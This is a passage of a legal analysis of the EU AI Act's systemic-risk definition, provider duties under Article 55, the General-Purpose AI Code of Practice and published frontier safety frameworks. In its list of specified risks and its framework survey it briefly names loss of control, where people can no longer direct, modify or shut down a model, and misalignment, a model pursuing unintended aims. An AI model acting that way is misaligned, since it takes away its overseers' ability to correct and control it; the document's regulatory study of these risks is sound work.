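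Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. Even a model that is not advanced can have a slight political slant, which matters little in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions of them. They consider such risks less severe than those from frontier capabilities but almost certainly present already. They concede that a test based on reach would burden more providers and strain the regulator's resources, and might distract it from the most dangerous models.

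If a model were designated for its reach alone, its provider would have to assess "systemic risks". The Act defines these as specific to high-impact capabilities, which the model might not have, so the provider could argue that it had nothing to assess. A court would probably resist a reading that made such designations pointless, even though the wording supports it.

### "Specific to" and the older models

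How serious that puzzle is depends on what "specific to" means. On the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk is specific to the most advanced models only if they significantly raise its level. They find support for this reading in the Act's definition of risk and in Recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with capabilities.

They would prefer the more open test but reject it because Article 51 identifies high-impact capabilities through benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation counted. The reference to Recital 110 supports their conclusion less than it seems to, because the same sentence of the recital states that systemic risks also increase with reach.

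Hacker and colleagues object that the Act leaves out serious harm from less advanced models, such as image models that people use to make fake nudes. They also describe a "moving target problem", in which a model may lose its systemic-risk status when better ones overtake it, even though its risks and uses have not changed.

That loss may be less common than they fear. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP does not weaken as a model ages, and Article 52(2) lets a provider contest the classification only when it notifies the Commission. Only providers whose models the Commission has designated may request reassessment after six months. The larger gap is for widely used models that never crossed the threshold. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that providers of those models have no comparable duties to monitor them after release or report serious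 incidents.

One reply is that any threshold is a choice about whom to burden. A legislature may want to spare small companies, draw a clear line or direct scarce staff to the most likely sources of danger, and none of this implies that models below the line are safe. Hacker and colleagues accept that such choices are legitimate. They object that the Act makes the choice part of the definition of systemic risk, so that harm from a model below the line does not count as systemic. They would define systemic risk independently of the threshold and state separately which models carry the duties. Under such a law, the ability to spread would matter much more in distinguishing systemic risks from others.

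The reply also doesn't show that training compute is the right basis for the threshold. Meyers and colleagues, whose project received support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and others, argue that compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Developers can now pass abilities from large models to small ones, or train small models to excel in one field.

The DSA closes part of the gap because it selects services by their number of users, regardless of how advanced their technology is. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, more than three times the DSA's threshold. But the DSA does not regulate how developers build models, as Böswald notes in an analysis that Uuk summarises. An older model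 used in thousands of small products could therefore avoid both the DSA's strictest duties and Article 55.

### ESM3, a model that spreads but may not count

ESM3 is a protein design model. A user enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in what is missing. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack. They base this on the model's documentation rather than on experiments, and other researchers they cite doubt that such tools add much real-world risk. Anyone can download the smallest version, and other software can use its output, so any danger it poses could spread easily.

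ESM3 may not be a general-purpose model, in which case the propagation clause makes no difference to it. The Commission's rule of thumb requires a general-purpose model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 works only with proteins. The Guidelines also give models trained specifically on physical systems as an example of models outside the Act's general-purpose rules.

Qureshi and colleagues think that even the smallest version exceeds the Commission's compute figure of 10^23 FLOP, but their numbers are inconsistent. They report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens (units of training data). The usual estimate, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Their figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. The downloadable version therefore probably fails the compute test too, while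 the largest passes it but remains well below 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission could still treat ESM3 as an exception to its rule of thumb and then designate it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, which suggests the drafters had biological risks in mind. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models, so it would first have to accept that a wide range of protein tasks amounts to "significant generality". The reference to biological sequences doesn't establish this, since a general-purpose language model can process them too.

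Qureshi and colleagues favour designation together with a revision of the Guidelines. They also suggest controlling exports of dangerous specialised models, or amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate them directly. An amendment would take longest, but it is the only one of these remedies that would bring specialised models under Article 55 without stretching the meaning of "general-purpose".

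## Does the Act require providers to foresee harm in what others build?

A definition imposes no duty by itself, so a provider cannot breach Article 3(65) or the propagation clause within it. Any duty to foresee harm in other companies' products must come from a provision that imposes obligations, the most important of which is Article 55(1)(b). *Article 55* requires providers to assess "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", and to mitigate them. It covers risks that could arise from developing a model, placing it on the market or using it.

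### How the definition enters the duty

Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a term defined in Article 3(65). The duty therefore covers risks that meet all the conditions of that definition, including the propagation clause. The definition also applies to the adversarial testing required by Article 55(1)(a), because the purpose of that testing is to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

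The propagation clause therefore helps determine which risks the provider must assess, but it does not specify how far the provider must look when assessing them. Similarly, a law requiring farmers to control "diseases that can spread between herds" would identify which diseases they must control. That wording would not by itself require a farmer to inspect the neighbours' cattle, although a farmer who ignored the neighbours altogether might control the disease badly.

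Any duty to look downstream depends more on the other words of Article 55(1)(b). "Possible" covers risks that have not yet caused harm. "Including their sources" means the provider must ask where a risk comes from, which could be the model or something a later company connects to it. "Use" extends the duty to what happens after release.

### Whose use counts

In Article 55, "use" probably includes use by others, not only by the provider. A provider could argue otherwise because the other two items in the list, developing a model and placing it on the market, are things the provider does. That argument is weak because Article 55 does not limit the word, whereas the definition of a deployer specifies under whose authority a system is used. Frontier developers also sell their models for others to use, and if that use didn't count, the duty would not cover most of the ways a released model can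 cause harm.

A provider could argue more plausibly that Article 55 concerns the use of models, while the customer in the chemistry example uses an AI system. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page largely undermines this argument by applying the provider's obligations even to a model "embedded in an AI system or a product". The recital refers to how the model is "provided", so it may mainly concern developers that sell their models inside their own products. But it shows that a model remains subject to Article 55 after it becomes part of something else.

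Recital 110 gives clearer support. The European Commission's text of the recital lists misuse, access to tools, release and distribution strategies, and "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk. The provider chooses how to release its model, but usually other people misuse it or remove its safeguards. The recital also mentions the capacity to control physical systems, which a model gains only when somebody connects it to them. An assessment that ignored how other people use the model would leave out much of this list.

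Recitals cannot settle the matter alone. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) fairly describes the Act's recitals as "nonbinding but clarifying". Under the settled case law of the Court of Justice, a recital can help a court choose between possible meanings of a provision, but it cannot override the provision or add a missing obligation. "Use" can easily have the wider meaning, so the recitals can support that reading. By contrast, Recital 114 mentions cooperating with others along the value chain only as an example, and Article 55 has no counterpart, so a provider would not break the law merely by cooperating with nobody.

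The value chain does appear in one binding provision close to Article 55. Under Article 56(2)(d), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, codes of practice should cover measures that take account of how systemic risks may "emerge and materialise along the AI value chain". The provision is addressed to the AI Office and the board of member states that advises it, so it does not bind providers directly. But the same paragraph lists these measures among the issues within the obligations of Articles 53 and 55. The legislature apparently thought that assessing a systemic risk already involved considering how it might develop downstream.

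### Three readings

The Act does not necessarily require a provider to foresee everything others might do. Article 55 can be read narrowly, broadly or somewhere in between, and each reading would require something different of the developer in the chemistry example.

On the narrow reading, the propagation clause only describes a kind of risk, and the provider has to study only its own model. It would test whether the model can help someone make a poison and whether its safeguards hold, but it would not have to consider the laboratory assistants that others might build with the model. The best argument for this reading is that the Act divides responsibilities between companies. Those that build and deploy AI systems have their own obligations, and Article 53 requires the provider to give them information without giving it a right to receive any back. It would be odd to require the provider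 to foresee what happens in products it has no right to inspect.

In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) also reads the Act as focused on models, but criticises it for this. He argues that Recital 110 treats systemic risk mainly as a technical property of a model and overlooks the settings and institutions that determine whether harm occurs. This criticism goes too far, because the recital lists misuse, tool access and release strategies among the influences on risk, and all three depend on what people do with a model.

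On the broad reading, the provider must trace how later uses of its model could lead to harm. It would have to look for the firm that fine-tunes the model on chemistry papers, the software company that adds the ordering tool and the supplier that puts the assistant on its website. The wording gives this reading some support, because any of these additions could be a "source" of risk. Another argument for it is that perhaps nobody else would examine how the parts combine. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) points out that companies that build on systemic-risk models generally have only transparency obligations unless their systems count as high-risk.

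The middle reading requires the provider to foresee types of downstream use but not particular products. The provider should anticipate that somebody will fine-tune its model for chemistry and that somebody will connect it to a purchasing tool, but it does not have to find out which companies will do so.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes a similar division, with duties allocated according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits and who can prevent it. Model providers can foresee generic dangers, such as help with malware or chemical weapons. An employer is better placed to notice that a hiring tool discriminates, and a hospital to notice that its doctors rely too heavily on a diagnostic tool.

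This allocation is sensible, but the Act supports it less than Teichmann's article suggests. The article quotes Article 55 as covering "novel risks" and Article 53 as requiring providers to document "foreseeable unintended outcomes". Neither phrase appears in those provisions, and the second comes from Annex IV, which concerns high-risk AI systems. Support for the middle reading must therefore come from the wording and purpose of Article 55 itself.

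### Wording and purpose

The word "use" is evidence against the narrow reading. If studying the model in isolation were enough, the reference to risks stemming from use would add very little to the reference to development. Supporters of the narrow reading could reply that the provider must consider use only to the extent that tests of the model reveal it, for example by asking the model the questions a poisoner might ask. But such tests already require the provider to imagine what users will do, and there is no obvious reason why it should consider a user typing questions but not a user with an ordering tool.

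The broad reading has the opposite problem of reading too much into the text. Article 55 doesn't exclude particular products, but "assess" does not naturally mean "trace", and the article doesn't require providers to identify their customers' customers. Article 55 doesn't state the middle reading either, but that reading matches the level of detail in Recital 110, which mentions tool access, release strategy and the removal of guardrails. A provider can consider these general conditions before any product exists.

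The Act's purpose counts heavily against the narrow reading. In the chemistry example, the information the model provides and the ordering tool may each be tolerable alone but dangerous together. A developer that tested only the model could miss this risk even if the model passed every test.

The broad reading seems to protect the public best, but only if providers can do what it demands. According to Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after it reaches the market. Some uses will surprise even a careful developer, so a duty to foresee all of them before release would mostly add paperwork. Recital 114 is a better fit because it expects providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "continuously", and a use that nobody could have predicted at release may become predictable months later, after several companies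 have built it.

This weakens the distinction between types and products. If the provider learns that one customer is selling an assistant that orders toxic chemicals without human approval, it can hardly justify ignoring the assistant by saying that it only has to consider types. The middle reading is better understood as a limit on how far the provider must search. It does not let the provider disregard a product it already knows about.

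### Proportionality and legal certainty

Under Article 56(2)(d), codes should contain measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. Proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, so it would affect the interpretation of Article 55 even for a provider that has not signed a code.

Cost may be a weaker objection to the broad reading than it seems. If 2,000 products used a model and each took an analyst a week to review, the work would occupy about 40 analysts for a year, which a company that spends billions on computing could afford. But the developer might have far more customers than that, and it would need access to products it has no right to inspect, many of which would change before the review ended. Most of the effort would also go into products with no plausible connection to a systemic risk, such as tools that summarise meetings.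 The developer could instead sort the products into, say, 30 types of use and concentrate on the few that combine a dangerous ability with a tool that can act on it.

Proportionality also means that the required depth of analysis should vary with the severity of the risk. For a risk of mass casualties, the developer might reasonably have to consider detailed combinations of tools, fine-tuning and users, which comes close to the broad reading. For less severe risks, a general description of likely uses might be enough.

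Legal certainty is a reason to prefer the narrow reading. Companies should be able to tell what the law requires before an authority fines them, and a duty to test a model is clearer than a duty to foresee what others might do with it. The broad reading is the least clear, because a provider could never be sure that it had traced enough uses.

But EU law tolerates a good deal of vagueness. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the Court of Justice upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped run cartels in markets where it did not trade. The consultancy argued that it could not have foreseen that the ban on anti-competitive agreements applied to it. The Court found the ban foreseeable enough, partly because professional firms can take legal advice about the risks of what they do. Frontier developers can also take legal advice, and they can consult the Guidelines and the Code.

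Article 101 reduces the problem further, because the Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model only if it infringed the Act "intentionally or negligently". Even on the broad reading, a provider should therefore escape a fine for missing a use that no competent provider would have anticipated. A provider that failed to consider an obvious type of use would find it harder to use the Act's wording as an excuse.

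The middle reading is the best overall, though not clearly the best on wording or certainty alone. Its weakness is that "type" can be read too broadly or too narrowly. A provider could say its assessment covers "scientific tools", which is too general to reveal much, while the Commission could insist on "chemistry assistants with purchasing tools", which almost describes the product. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on the question. A useful test would be whether the description is specific enough to change which experiments the provider runs. Unlike "scientific tools", "agents that can order chemicals" would pass because it would lead the provider to test the model with such a tool attached.

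### What "reasonably foreseeable" demands

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appears in the definition of systemic risk that Article 55 relies on, not in Article 55 itself. As explained earlier, that definition does not require the way a risk spreads to be foreseeable. Whether the provider did enough to assess the risk is a separate question. A provider cannot assess a route that nobody could have imagined, so foreseeability has to limit the duty in practice even where the definition doesn't require it.

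The word "reasonably" makes the standard objective. It concerns what a competent developer in the provider's position would anticipate, so a provider cannot excuse itself by showing that its staff never thought of the possibility. Following common industry practice may not be an excuse either. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The case has no authority in the EU, but its reasoning would suit Article 55 well, particularly if every frontier developer skipped the same inexpensive test.

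The nearest comparison within the Act is "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines for AI systems. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* gives two examples for high-risk systems: a busy doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it, and an operator who uses the tool on patients outside its intended scope. The provider has to consider such behaviour in its risk management, warn about it in the instructions and design human oversight with it in mind. Teichmann describes the test as what a reasonable provider ought to predict, given current knowledge of human behaviour and the setting, and likens it to negligence.

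Article 55 contains no express duty to foresee misuse, and supporters of the narrow reading can point out that the legislature knew how to write one. Another explanation for the omission is that the drafters could not simply have copied the definition of misuse in Article 3(13). It refers to a departure from the system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose AI model has no single purpose to depart from. Recital 110 shows that the drafters did have misuse of models in mind.

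EU product safety law has the same limitation. Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, manufacturers must consider misuse that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. The General Product Safety Regulation judges whether a consumer product is safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. These rules work well for a ladder, whose manufacturer can predict that somebody will stand on the top step. A model developer is more like a steelmaker, who can anticipate that the steel may end up in ladders, knives or bridges without knowing the design of every bridge. The middle reading requires roughly that degree of foresight.

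The 2026 Omnibus contains the most detailed statement of what foreseeability requires. It added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Even if a provider did not intend such output, the ban applies if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The outcome must also be possible without "significant technical modification". Under Recital 12 of the amendment, safeguards must match the state of the art, and providers should correct misuse that they observe or that others report.

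The new ban gives providers a fairly clear limit on what they must foresee, but its exclusion of technical modification does not transfer easily to Article 55. Recital 110 treats the removal of guardrails as a factor in systemic risk, and removing them may take the kind of modification that the ban leaves out. The comparison also supports concerns about legal certainty, because in 2026 the legislature spelled out what providers must foresee under the ban but left Article 55 unchanged.

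A provider does not have to eliminate every risk it foresees. Teichmann argues that high-risk systems may keep some residual risk (the risk left after mitigation) if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that standard, which comes from safety engineering, a provider can stop when the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The reductions a provider can achieve change with the state of the art, so a residual risk that is acceptable today may not be in two years.

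There are two problems with applying this to systemic-risk models. First, Article 9, which accepts residual risk, governs only high-risk systems, while Article 55 requires providers to "mitigate" without stating when they have done enough. Second, even for high-risk systems, the standard is partly Teichmann's own addition. The Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which depends on what is possible, while "reasonably practicable" also depends on cost. Proportionality would probably make cost relevant under Article 55 too, but for a risk of mass casualties it would justify omitting very few precautions.

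### Uncertainty as a legal category

Carey locates the problem in the Act's concept of "systemic risk" rather than in the wording of any one article. Carey argues that the Act uses the term to stand in for not knowing what powerful models will do, which makes uncertainty a permanent legal category. The thresholds are based on earlier models, and courts and regulators will have to find experts to tell them what the category contains.

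Carey uses an example from King and Thornhill to show what happens when a law depends on science that later changes. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, because scientists thought this would protect stocks. Experts later questioned the rule because catching the large fish left a poorer genetic stock to breed from. The example can also support the opposite conclusion, since the rule went wrong because it was so specific, and a general duty to avoid depleting the stock could have adapted to the new evidence. Carey recognises that rigid rules adapt badly while open ones leave companies unsure what to do.

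Khutsishvili adds that the Act defines risk by probability and severity, which assumes that somebody can estimate both. Nobody can do so precisely for many harms from general-purpose AI models, but an assessment can be useful without precise numbers. The developer in the chemistry example doesn't need to know the probability of a poisoning to see that connecting the model to an ordering tool would increase it.

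Carey also objects that the Act lets providers decide what systemic risk means. They have most of the expertise, and they are likely to favour risks they can measure. Carey cites the third draft of the Code, which moved risks to fundamental rights to a list for "potential consideration". A draft cannot show how the final Code treats those risks, and providers do not make the final decision, since the Commission can evaluate their models and find their assessments inadequate. The worry is still reasonable, because the Commission will often start from the provider's account of what it considered.

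Carey's third criticism, the most relevant to foresight, is that the Act regulates systemic risk only at the level of the model, even though it takes a system to turn a model's potential for systemic risk into harm. Carey calls this a "blind spot". Its size depends on how Article 55 is read. On the narrow reading, it is as serious as Carey suggests. On the middle reading, the provider has to consider how typical systems could turn its model's abilities into harm, which closes much of the gap. Some of the gap remains because the provider may foresee that some products will lack human checks but cannot install those checks itself. Carey considers giving downstream companies more duties but warns that small ones might struggle to comply.

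### Fines and compensation

Article 55 imposes a regulatory duty that applies whether or not anyone is harmed. A developer that never considered whether its model could help someone make a poison would breach it even if nobody was poisoned. If a developer assessed the risk competently and adopted suitable safeguards, it might comply fully even though a customer still poisoned someone. The Commission does not have to prove that the breach caused an injury, and its fines do not compensate victims.

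Compensation depends on civil liability, which usually requires causation. Under the Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, as Teichmann describes it, a court would have presumed causation if a provider broke a rule of the AI Act meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, unless the provider rebutted the presumption. Teichmann treats the proposal as still pending, but Kierans and colleagues report that the EU abandoned it in early 2025. Victims therefore have to rely on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

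Under that directive, a victim does not have to prove negligence but must show that a defective product caused the damage. Foreseeability matters here too, because reasonably foreseeable use is one of the factors in deciding whether a product is defective. A court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. It is unclear whether Article 55 is such a requirement. A victim could argue that it exists to prevent this harm, while the developer could reply that it concerns risks "at Union level" and was not written to protect individuals.

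Kierans and colleagues would hold AI companies responsible for downstream harm even when someone else misuses the model. They compare these companies to nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The comparison fits a model that is stolen better than one that is sold to customers, because a developer earns money by letting other companies build with its model, whereas a nuclear operator tries to keep everyone away from its fuel.

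## How does the Code of Practice apply the clause?

The Act requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. The Code sets out the steps, and the propagation clause matters most in the first, when a signatory decides which risks to study.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires a signatory to complete a full assessment before it places a systemic-risk model on the market. The signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

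Article 55 does not specify whose "use" of a model counts, but the Code's glossary defines the term as use by the signatory or by other actors. A signatory therefore has to consider what happens in its customers' products as part of this assessment, although the Code cannot change what the Act means.

### The filter

Appendix 1.2.1 turns three conditions from Article 3(65) into "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk: it is linked to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain.

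Because the Code refers to the spread of the impact, a signatory might concede that thousands of products inherit a flaw but argue that its effects stay small and local in each one. Recital (i) of the Code makes this argument difficult because signatories agree to interpret the appendix in good faith and, when in doubt, in light of the Act's definition.

Appendix 1.2.2 adds six "contributing characteristics". A risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, materialise quickly, set off other risks or chain reactions, be hard to reverse, or allow a few actors or events to cause disproportionate harm. These features support treating a risk as systemic, but the Code does not weight them or require any of them.

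The impact's ability to spread is thus essential, while a model's reach is only a contributing characteristic. Chain reactions are also optional, although they are central to systemic risk in finance.

### Four risks that skip the filter

Under Measure 2.1, a signatory must always identify four specified systemic risks, which Appendix 1.4 describes:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
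- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The drafters considered the essential characteristics when compiling this list, so a signatory does not apply the propagation clause to these risks again. The developer in the chemistry example could not leave chemical weapons out of its assessment by arguing that any misuse would stay within one product, and could only argue later that the risk was small.

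A signatory must assess any other risk before treating it as systemic. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers should look beyond the four for risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. The signatory first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic, based on the five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, which match the interests named in Article 3(65). It must take account of outside research, what it knows about its own and similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk, applying the propagation clause as it does so, and decides which risks are systemic.

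### A biased model in hiring software

Suppose a systemic-risk model slightly favours job applicants whose CVs follow a pattern more common among men, and 2,000 hiring products use the model to rank candidates. The signatory could hardly leave this bias off its initial list, because the Code of Practice includes non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on and lists discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk.

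The bias would probably satisfy the propagation clause too. All 2,000 products inherit it from one model, and the clause requires only that the impact can spread. Hiring companies may write their own instructions for the model, test for bias and have people review the rankings. These checks might stop the bias in some products, but a signatory that has not seen them has little reason to assume that they stop it in most.

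Market impact is less certain, because each employer would see only a few dubious rejections and someone would have to add them up. The total could still be large. If each product ranks 5,000 applicants a year and the bias denies one in 200 of them an interview, that is 25 people per product, or 50,000 across 2,000 products.

The bias would most likely be excluded because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Older models were biased too, and on the reading that Hacker and colleagues think prevails, a risk qualifies only if an advanced model significantly raises its level. A signatory could present tests in which its new model was no more biased than its previous one, and assess the bias no further.

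The best reply is that employers would use a more capable model differently. An employer might let a weak model sort CVs by keyword but let a strong one conduct interviews and reject candidates on its own. The harm could then grow even if the model were biased less often. It is unclear whether that growth would count as specific to the model's capabilities or only as a result of wider use.

In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting call the link to frontier capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They urge the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to that frontier, and they wrote the chapter assuming that about 5 to 15 providers would have to comply. On their view, the propagation clause would probably rarely decide a case by itself, since a harm could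 spread easily through the value chain without being specific to frontier capabilities.

### From scenarios to a decision

If the signatory treats hiring bias as a systemic risk, Measure 2.2 requires it to develop scenarios in which the harm could occur. Their number and detail need only be "appropriate". One scenario might be that a ranking tool inherits the model's bias and employers reject low-ranked applicants without reading their CVs.

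Measure 3.3 requires the signatory to build on these scenarios by modelling the risk, specifying the pathways through which it might materialise. A pathway that ended with the model's output would leave out the employers and the point at which applicants lose their interviews.

Downstream spread also affects the estimate of probability and severity under Measure 3.4. Testing the model might show that it disadvantages one applicant in 200, but not that 10 million people a year apply through products that use it. The signatory needs both figures to estimate 50,000 lost interviews. But the Code allows qualitative estimates, so the signatory could give a score such as "moderate" without calculating how many people the bias affects.

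Spread matters less in Measure 4.1, under which the signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Other measures, such as risk estimates, are optional. The decision must take account of the earlier analysis and include a safety margin, for example in case people get around the safeguards. But the tiers can be the same regardless of how many products use the model.

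Capability tiers are poorly suited to bias, because a more biased model is not a more capable one. For risks other than the four it specifies, the Code lets signatories use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A signatory might set a maximum difference between men's and women's interview rates, measured in several typical hiring products. It could choose a lenient limit and find the bias acceptable, but it would have to justify that choice.

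Measure 7.3 lets the AI Office check such choices. The signatory must explain in its Model Report its "uncertainties and assumptions" about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. If a signatory assumed that every hiring product would have human review, it would have to disclose this, and the AI Office could compare the assumption with products on the market. The requirement fits the middle reading of Article 55, since a signatory can state assumptions about types of product without tracing individual customers.

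The Model Report must also describe how the signatory looked for risks of the five types. Measure 7.3 does not expressly require a list of the risks the signatory rejected, but Measure 10.1 requires the signatory to keep track of its key decisions in case the AI Office asks for them. Signatories publish only summaries of their Model Reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

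### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks to assess, and the second draft kept it there a month later. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to the list for potential consideration that Carey criticises.

The treatment of downstream context changed less. The first draft already listed access to tools, release strategy and the number of business users and end-users as sources of risk, all of which remain in Appendix 1.3.3. The first draft also described risks by features such as speed, visibility and whether they could cascade. The final text makes spread across the value chain an essential characteristic, so discrimination must now meet a criterion that did not apply to it when it was on the mandatory list.

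Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because it thought the draft did too little to protect access to reliable information. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the final text, arguing that the Code went far beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

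The final text restores some of what the third draft removed. Every signatory must now consider fundamental rights when it lists possible systemic risks. Appendix 1.3.1 also includes capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement" of those rights as a possible source of systemic risk. If the AI Office informs signatories that bias in hiring products is a concern, they must take that into account, so the Commission can draw attention to discrimination without rewriting the Code. A signatory may still conclude that the bias is not systemic and stop analysing it.

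There is a reasonable case for the Code's priorities. Frontier capabilities probably increase the danger of a biological attack more than the danger that a job applicant is unfairly rejected, and the Act separately treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk. But the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and each maker of hiring software sees only its own product. The propagation clause does not justify the priorities, because bias in a model can spread through the value chain at least as easily as help with a chemical weapon.

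The order of priority matters even more because many providers will use the Code, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes as the default way to demonstrate compliance.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, as it stood in September 2026, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. The list has shrunk since August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, and the Commission does not explain why. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, in which case the Safety and Security chapter does not apply to them.

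Meta is still not on the list, and neither are Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that Meta has accepted a different code, on the transparency of AI-generated content.

### What the published frameworks measure

Each signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a framework describing how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk. The AI Office receives the unredacted version, while the public may see only a summary. The material published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind focuses on what models can do and contains little about how a danger would spread through other companies' products.

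OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company announced in May 2026, is its public summary for the purposes of the Code. It covers only the four specified risks. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. It does not mention the value chain.

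The single-incident figures suit a cyberattack better than small harms repeated across 2,000 products. The 50,000 lost interviews in the hiring example would result from separate decisions, none of which would come close to either figure. The definition is open-ended, so OpenAI could still count such a harm as systemic, but none of its four categories covers it.

OpenAI's framework accounts for other companies' products indirectly. Its highest tier for biological risk includes a model that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to tools and equipment. OpenAI also treats the capabilities it measures as a minimum, because better software around a model may let it do more. OpenAI can do this without knowing which customers will supply the tools or software. But the tiers describe what a model could do with them, regardless of how many products might provide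 them.

OpenAI's framework has narrower conditions for updating a Model Report than the Code does. Its example is integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk, whereas the Code's corresponding example covers changes in how anyone integrates the model into AI systems.

The gap is clearer for harmful manipulation. OpenAI lists no tiers for it and currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three specified risks. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing a model beforehand. That is plausible, since an influence operation depends on how people use a model over time. But Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for every identified systemic risk, and Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified ones. Unless the AI Office's version contains more, OpenAI's framework falls short of the Code here.

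Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with a California law and other regulatory requirements. The announcement mentioned cyberattacks, weapons of mass harm, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, so its list covered all four systemic risks the Code names. The company describes tiers for evaluating model capabilities. It also studies discrimination but lists that work separately, so bias does not appear to affect whether Anthropic considers a model's systemic risks acceptable.

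Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on critical capability levels. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further mitigations. The April 2026 version covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Its risk areas do not include discrimination.

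The mandatory list may already have influenced what companies study. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared earlier frameworks with the Code's measures, OpenAI tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's newer framework and Anthropic's current one both add manipulation, and neither covers any risk beyond the four the Code specifies.

A framework can go further, as in the example that METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, wrote for a hypothetical developer. It defines systemic risk to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. The developer would assess the four specified risks, then look for others specific to its model's capabilities.

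Wider coverage would achieve little if the criteria for acceptable risk were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve providers and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for significant actions like pausing development. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. This works especially badly for flaws that spread through the value chain. If every major model introduced the same bias into hiring products, each developer could truthfully report that its model was no worse than the rest.

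## Who must foresee the risks of a fine-tuned model?

In the chemistry example, the laboratory assistant runs on a version of the model that a second firm trained further on chemistry papers, not the version the original developer tested. If that training made the model more dangerous, somebody should have considered the change beforehand, but no article of the Act specifies who. Recital 109 limits a provider's obligations "to that modification or fine-tuning", but does not define when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider.

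### The one-third rule

The European Commission fills this gap in section 3.2 of the Guidelines. It considers a downstream modifier to be the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

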